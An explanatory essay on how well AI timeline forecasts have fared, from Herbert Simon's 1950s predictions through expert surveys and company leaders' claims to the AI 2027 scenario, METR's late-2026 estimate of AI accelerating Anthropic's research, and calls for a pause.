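| Most theories in psychology are computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Not yet |

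Only the chess prediction came true on a clear date. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years late. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Some mathematicians might not call that result important, but by 2026 AI systems had settled questions that were certainly important. In the 1990s some listeners mistook pieces by the composer David Cope's program for Bach, though that is not quite the same as persuading critics of their merit. Psychologists use computer models, but most of their theories still take other forms.

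Simon judged his own predictions more generously. According to Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, he said in a 1994 interview that all of them had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four. Deep Blue won three years after that interview and 40 years after the talk, so Simon's correction was much more accurate than his original forecast.

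The chess date mattered because many early AI researchers believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding intelligence in general. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so even a correct chess date would have been a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive.

### Simon's two forecasts of 1960

In 1960, Simon made his most quoted forecast, that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that the surrounding passage is less dramatic, because Simon expected people to keep many jobs even then. His reason was comparative advantage, the principle that each task should go to whoever is relatively better at it.

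Simon explained how this would work in an essay the same year about how companies would be managed in 1985. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. A company gains more by using computers for arithmetic, so it employs fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Simon concluded machines would take over routine, well-defined tasks, and people would move into maintenance, design, management and personal services. He also thought engineers were much further from replacing human eyes, hands and legs than from replacing office calculation.

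Langlois judges that these predictions "hold up remarkably well". But in the same essay, Simon predicted that machines would be able to perform every human function in an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years", and wrote that it would be surprising if they did not match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. Both dates were badly wrong. The successful predictions depended on which tasks would be cheapest to hand over to machines, which Simon could reason about without knowing when a machine would match a person at all of them.

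Langlois made his own forecast, that it would continue to make economic sense to build machines that do a narrow set of things very well. Companies now compete to build general-purpose models, so his forecast has held up less well than the essay he praised.

### What other early experts expected

Other experts made predictions like Simon's. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that an explosive advance, in which machines design better machines, would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his guess to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

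A more famous quotation from Minsky is doubtful. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Muehlhauser found that Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and that the article was unreliable in other ways. For example, it gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, but a 1972 survey included some of them. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. By 2022, the first two groups' dates had passed, and the largest group, whose prediction is rarely quoted, had been right to expect a longer wait.

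After about 1973, few experts gave dates. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that success would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and take between five and 500 years. He was honest that ideas were missing, but his range was too wide for any government to plan around.

### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala tried to study the record systematically, using a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common.

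Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support this. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy Armstrong and Sotala could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, had more support. Of 62 predictions that they classed as expert, 21 placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead.

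Forecasters can honestly keep moving a predicted date back. Suppose an event has the same 3.4% chance of happening every year. The chance that it has not happened after 20 years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so the median date is 20 years away. If the event still hasn't happened in a decade, the median date will again be 20 years away. But a forecaster who reasons this way should admit to having learned nothing about how close the event is.

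Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, came from a mistake. In AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Katja Grace explains that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. The same people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by field.

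| Who made the prediction | Share placing AI 10–25 years ahead | Share placing it more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, but this does not show which group is more accurate. People who already think AGI is near are probably more likely to devote their careers to it.

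AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, also removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. Most of these were made after 2000, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives their median date as 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements did, perhaps because people with surprising views are more eager to announce them. Even the cleaned collection is narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of it came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and one blogger's interviews.

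### What thousands of researchers said

Surveys avoid some of this selection by asking people who have not volunteered a date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the largest such surveys, which covered 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. All of them had recently published at leading AI venues. The paper compares their answers with those from a similar survey in 2016.

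Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Each gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this happening. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the averaged forecast reached 50%.

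| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two columns should be close, because an occupation is made up of tasks, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think of obstacles, but Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. The wording of the task question also had a large effect. People asked to give a year for each probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people asked to give a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

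The 2047 date is therefore not a measurement. The change between surveys is more informative because the questions stayed almost the same. The expected wait for machines that could do every task fell from 37 years to 24 in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a smaller panel's answers to similar questions, collected between April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median year of 2050. The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance of no AGI this century. Including it moves the 50% point to about 2057, by linear interpolation between the panel's published figures. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no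 more than five times the cost. That is less demanding than the task question in the earlier surveys, which by itself should have produced an earlier date, but the panel's date was later. The comparison is loose, though, because the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and it was asked when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI arrives.

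*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows a group of individual forecasters and finds that they shortened their timelines in 2023 and 2024, mostly lengthened them in 2025, and shortened them again in the first months of 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert and finds none especially reliable.

### Late warnings

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular dangers and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants forecast whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting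 Research Institute, 2025).

The superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. An observer who had trusted the two groups equally on this subject should now put 79% of that trust in the experts, because they gave the result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the institute highlighted this question because the result was so surprising, so, like a list of failed predictions, it is not a fair sample. Across the 38 tournament questions with known answers, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well.

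It can become clear within weeks that a forecast dates progress too late. In spring 2026 the institute's expert panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The best result on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Experts had expected a little more than one doubling in eight months, and most of it came in under three weeks. The timing of METR's results is partly chance, but that doesn't fully explain why forecasters had expected so little progress in the rest of the year.

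AI's progress in research mathematics surprised people by a wider margin. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI was more than a decade away from proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal and from solving a Millennium Prize problem. AI systems had done both by the end of 2026. They also gave only a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. That forecast is still open, and the mathematical results do not settle it because it also covers physical work such as wiring a house.

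The sceptical philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the AI methods of the day would not lead to human-level intelligence. Half a century later, Muehlhauser found the argument largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus's prediction about chess was much less accurate, and he lost to a program at MIT in 1967. A longer version of Keenable's timeline now lists 44 missed predictions. Only two were too pessimistic about AI, including Dreyfus's about chess.

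Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1963 that experts might predict advances too late because people extend the recent past along a straight line, while technology tends to grow exponentially. Suppose a machine's ability, on some scale, rises from 1 to 2 in its first year. Someone who expects it to gain one point a year will predict that it reaches 32 after 31 years. If it doubles every year, it reaches 32 after five. Forecasters can just as easily predict advances too early, because many exponential trends slow down, and Simon and Newell had also seen rapid early progress.

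Most of the expired dates were for machines that could do everything a person can, while the clearest late warnings concerned a single skill that a computer or a judge can check, such as solving an Olympiad problem. An expert might therefore predict too late a date for the next benchmark and too early a date for AGI, and accuracy on one would be weak evidence of accuracy on the other.

### Dates from company leaders

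AI company leaders know about unreleased models and planned spending, which should help them predict the next year or two. The table lists some of their dated claims.

| Who and when | Claim | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people | 2025 | Expired |
| Elon Musk, 2022 | AGI | 2029 | Open |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any human | 2025 | Expired |
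| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Expired |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Expired, but too vague to score |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Open |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | Automated AI research (a goal) | March 2028 | Open |

Musk, who runs Tesla and xAI, has six entries in Keenable's longer timeline, more than anyone else, and four of them are about self-driving cars. The timeline includes only misses, but it shows that his dates for both cars and AI have repeatedly been too early. His 2029 date for AGI, recorded in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, is still three years away. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 against it.

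Amodei's claim about code was wrong for the industry but less clearly wrong for his own company. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in autumn 2025 that AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff added to its products and systems. Yet employees reported that AI made them only 20% to 40% faster. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, but the share of code was a poor thing to predict because it can approach 100% while people still decide what to write and check whether the code works.

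#### Anthropic's early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027", meaning systems that surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work on their own for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A blog post about the submission attributes the forecast to an essay by Amodei, but he wrote there only that such AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Anthropic also used weaker wording elsewhere in the submission, writing that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Readers could take these statements as anything from a reasonable possibility to a confident prediction.

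Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant its prediction had about a 50% chance of coming true. He put the chance at about 6%, mainly because AI would have to improve much faster than existing trends implied. He proposed counting the prediction as failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly cannot do any of three things: run AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory, or automate the great majority of remote office jobs.

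The question is still open. AI can already prove unsolved theorems, one of the abilities in Amodei's description, but people still direct most AI research. If powerful AI does not arrive in time, Greenblatt's Brier score will be below 0.01 and Anthropic's, on his assumption, will be 0.25. An observer who trusted both equally should then lower their trust in Anthropic's view from 50% to about 35%. If powerful AI does arrive in time, Greenblatt will score 0.88, and the observer's trust in Anthropic's view should instead rise to about 89%. Greenblatt would not feel safe if the date passed without it, since he thinks AI this capable is more likely than not within ten years.

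#### Incentives

An early date can help a company raise money, recruit staff and get officials to listen. The MIT researcher Patrick Winston admitted in 1982 that when AI funding was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". These incentives do not show that any particular leader is insincere. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found an AI company, so the leaders of AI companies would tend to give early dates even if they all said exactly what they believed. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this kind of selection shifts the median forecast about two decades earlier, and that the tendency to publicise exciting dates shifts it by less than a decade.

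Forecasters can also have incentives to give late dates. An academic who says "fifty years" sounds sober and will probably retire before anyone can check the forecast, and a company that wants to avoid regulation may prefer officials to think there is plenty of time. Because incentives push in both directions, they are a reason to check a forecast but not to assume the opposite.

Forecasters could make their forecasts easier to check by saying what they expect to see before the final date. Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for naming a date, but complained that, apart from the claims about code, it had published no predictions for early 2026. He worked out what Anthropic's view implied, including that AI would roughly triple the speed of research engineers by June 2026 and do virtually all of their work by December. If Anthropic had published such a list, outsiders could have begun to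 judge its forecast a year before the date it named.

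## AI 2027 and other dates taken from trend models

Some forecasters measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend to estimate when it will cross a chosen threshold. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the near future published in April 2025, gives the best-known date of this kind. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 and builds superintelligence, AI far beyond any human expert. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills everyone. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. He and Eli Lifland have since revised their forecasts several times. As of December 2026, the 2027 date has not passed, though newspapers treated one of those revisions as a failed prophecy.

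### From task lengths to a date

The calculation starts with METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. When *AI 2027* appeared, the best model's horizon was about 15 minutes. The forecasters estimated how long the horizon takes to double, then chose the horizon at which AI could replace an AI company's programmers. That choice is a matter of opinion. In 2025 Lifland chose ten years of work, and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks.

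If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is

months to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

The table applies this to an invented case in which the horizon is one hour at the start of 2026 and a working year has 2,000 hours. A threshold of one working year is then about 11 doublings away, or 60 months at 5.5 months per doubling. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

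| Threshold | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | 4 months at first, then ever faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks of work | August 2029 | August 2028 | November 2027 |
| 1 year | January 2031 | August 2029 | April 2028 |
| 3 years | October 2031 | March 2030 | June 2028 |
| 10 years | July 2032 | October 2030 | August 2028 |

Small changes in the inputs move the date by years. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and his threshold from three years to one. In the invented case, those two changes bring the date forward from October 2031 to August 2029. He shortened the doubling time mainly because of new METR data, and lowered the threshold because the latest Claude model had impressed him.

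The last step is to add the speed-up from AI doing AI research. Suppose AI doubles the speed of software research but has no effect on the supply of computing power. The original model averaged the two rates, so overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast. The 44 months of progress behind the August 2029 date would then take 29 months, which would move the date to June 2028. In the actual model, the speed-up grows day by day as AI improves. The forecasters ran the calculation many times with inputs drawn from ranges, which produced a spread of dates, and then used their judgement to adjust the result.

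### A physicist reads the code

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym published a long critique of the model. It focused on the ever-faster curve, which the forecasters had given about 40% of the weight. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. In the invented case that period is 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in May 2029, whatever the starting horizon or the threshold. When someone tested the original code by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

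The forecasters had offered little evidence for this particular curve. The physicist fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The critique also showed that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model. In a second version of the model, the forecasters had set an important date by hand, though readers could easily have thought it came from a curve fitted to test scores.

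Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded that the graph was misleading, promised to correct the documentation and awarded the critic $500. But he defended the approach, arguing that nobody has good data on some of the most important factors and that leaving them out does not make a model more accurate. He challenged critics to build a better model. He also thought that even someone very confident that doublings would not speed up by themselves should give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He later agreed that having so many hand-set inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast.

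The physicist was right that the model mostly expressed its makers' opinions, but its dates were not necessarily too early. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later revision of the growth rate, from about 3.3 times a year to about 10 times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A single shift to a faster, steady rate would explain these figures as well as continual acceleration would.

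Forecasters who extended the existing trend also made errors. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisited his March 2025 projections of where the trend would lead by the end of 2026 and found that progress had been faster than they implied. Over the same 18 months, superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

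### Revisions in both directions

The table gives the two men's median dates. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
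|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 after corrections to the model and new evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Over the preceding years, both men had moved their forecasts earlier by much more. According to AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo leads, his median was around 2070 in 2018 and had reached 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

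When the project published a new model around the turn of 2026, the Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The business magazine Inc. said the expert had predicted the end of humanity in 2027. In the scenario, AI takes another year or two to automate the economy before the darker ending, so the headline was also wrong about the event.

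AI Futures Project published a correction after several newspapers implied that the team had been confident about 2027. The newspapers had also compared the old modal year with newer medians and model outputs, which made the delay look longer than it was. Some attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, but at the time those dates came from Lifland's more cautious inputs. The team admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new modal year prominently. Kokotajlo's old and new medians were less than three years apart, and nine months had passed in the meantime.

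By August the forecasters had become somewhat less confident in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

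This method has a threshold that is easier to interpret, but people disagree about the starting value. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 for other programmers but thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The same formula gives September 2027 if current uplift is 4 and October 2029 if it is 1.1, so this disagreement moves the date by about two years.

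### Marking the scenario against 2025

*AI 2027* contained many intermediate predictions, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked those for the first year. The graders compared how fast each quantity had moved with the scenario and estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%, and by August they estimated 70% to 90%.

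Some predictions were much more accurate than others. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the erroneous graph that the physicist had criticized. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, although competition between the leading companies was closer than the scenario had suggested.

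The single percentage depends on how the graders combined these results. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the graders averaged by category instead. The quantity furthest behind, at about 17% of the predicted level, was how much AI speeds up AI research. It was also the most important to the story, because OpenBrain could not have reached superintelligence within the year without a large speed-up.

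AI 2027 places its rapid advance 21 to 33 months after publication, or roughly the calendar year 2027. If progress ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, the advance would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would last from August 2027 to around December 2028. The graders expected 2028 to 2030, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

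In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The investigators spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews with staff, and examined unreleased models and internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures.

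The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and attributed the acceleration's start in late 2025 partly to other causes.

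Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR's researchers thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The case for sustained acceleration depends partly on models that only Anthropic and its chosen investigators have seen.

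If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. Suppose each normally supplies half the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the investigation or see the removed evidence.

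Finding better methods also takes researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling the rate with the same computing power then requires 3² = 9 times as much research labour. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which led Cotra to a rough estimate of ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but staff reports may be too high, and changing Cotra's assumptions would change her estimate a great deal.

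### The forecast of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The term roughly means AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the team urged companies and governments to begin one.

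The team converted METR's figures into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI alone (about 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). That would put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the team's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. If METR's estimate is right, the team expected the acceleration too late, despite being known for early dates, and the August forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92.

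The forecasters used several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
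| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods mostly use data from one company and several depend on the same METR estimate. The February date is the least convincing, because the model behind it gave the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance. The model's structure may be wrong, and keeping only its most extreme runs does not fix that. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model gave a later date.

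Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, although they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. They were also unsure why their earlier model had been wrong. Some of this caution appeared in the news coverage. In the Defense One article *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reported that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", ten months after other headlines had announced a delay.

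### No acceleration at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to extra computing power and organizational investment.

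Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, then said in an interview published on 29 November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The lab may have changed its mind, but both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing much of the research while progress only continues at its old pace. Executives also have reasons to make their products sound revolutionary.

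Anthropic may be further ahead in automating research, or its index may overstate the change. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make later growth look faster. DeepMind's report is good evidence that having AI write most of the code does not by itself double the pace of progress, but it is weaker evidence about 2027 because it covers only one company up to October.

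### "Situational Awareness" after two years

The June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also took its date from trends. Aschenbrenner projected that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms would each keep growing about threefold a year, and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Readers often remember this as a stronger claim, that AGI will come in 2027.

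A scorecard from mid-2026 graded eight of the essay's predictions. It rated three as on track: AI outpacing college graduates at knowledge work, progress in computing power and algorithms, and investment, which had exceeded the forecast. It marked as wrong the prediction that open models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead, because the best Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. AGI by 2027 and a formal American government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 were still open, and two later predictions, about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence, were too early to grade.

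The scorecard has no separate grade for AI revenue, which was well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year. Its one "wrong" verdict is also disputable, because the very best models remained proprietary, as the essay had also predicted. Someone who graded only that narrower claim would have marked it correct, but the grader used the broader reading because Aschenbrenner's case for guarding AI secrets depended on it. Even with the inputs right, Aschenbrenner could still be wrong about AGI, because that forecast also depended on his judgment of how much ability a given amount of computing power would produce.

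### Scoring 2027 before it happens

In January 2026, only the predictions *AI 2027* made for 2025 could be scored. Many of the events it predicted for that year were behind schedule, which was a reason to expect the later ones to come late too. But a forecaster who changes a date is reporting a new belief, not the outcome of the old forecast. The newspapers that treated Kokotajlo's revision as a failure also in effect assumed that progress would stay slow, and within three months he had moved his dates earlier.

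The November forecast does not show that the scenario was right either, because it relies on an uncertain estimate from one company, and the same forecasters had moved their dates by a year or more in each direction within two years. Their record is a good reason to take the late 2020s seriously, though it lends little support to any particular month. If no automated coder has arrived by the end of December 2026, that will not settle whether the forecasts are right, since even Kokotajlo's August forecast gave only a 10% chance of one by then.

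If 2027 passes uneventfully, how much trust the AI 2027 team should lose depends on which forecast people score. At the launch, Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a 20% chance that events would move at least that fast. If they don't, that forecast would get a Brier score of 0.04. The team made a stronger forecast in November 2026, when one member gave a 65% chance, and another 35%, that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, they will score 0.42 and 0.12 respectively. If it does, those scores will be reversed.

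## Claims that the time to act is running out

People who expect dangerous AI within a few years often name an earlier date after which they think it will be too late to prevent the danger. The time before that date, while a measure is still possible or useful, is an action window. Some calculate the date by working back from the expected harm. If the harm is expected at the end of 2030 and a new law takes three years from decision to effect, legislators have to decide by the end of 2027. Others pick a date without calculating it, because people tend to put off decisions that have no deadline.

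A deadline for action is harder to check than a forecast. At the end of 2027 anyone will be able to see whether AI has automated office work, but the chance to act can pass without any visible event. To judge a claimed deadline, readers need to know what the person giving the warning thinks will become impossible afterwards. Often the action would still be possible but would cost more or work less well.

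Climate researchers from Utrecht and Oxford calculated a "point of no return", the latest year in which governments could start cutting emissions strongly and still meet a temperature target, according to the University of Oxford. For a two-thirds chance of staying below 2°C of warming, that year was 2035 if the share of renewable energy then rose by 2 percentage points a year. If it rose by 5 points a year, governments could start about ten years later. The latest starting year therefore depends on the target, the odds people will accept and the strength of the measure. Three prominent warnings about AI included no such calculation.

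### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the companies would not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

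The open letter's signers wanted a six-month pause to start immediately, but they named no date after which a pause would be impossible. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) conceded that the new regulators and other measures in the letter would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but the institute hoped that a pause would channel the political will to create them. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which suggests that it chose that length partly to make the request acceptable.

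No leading company announced the pause the signers wanted. In April, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company was not yet training GPT-5. But in May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later said beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July.

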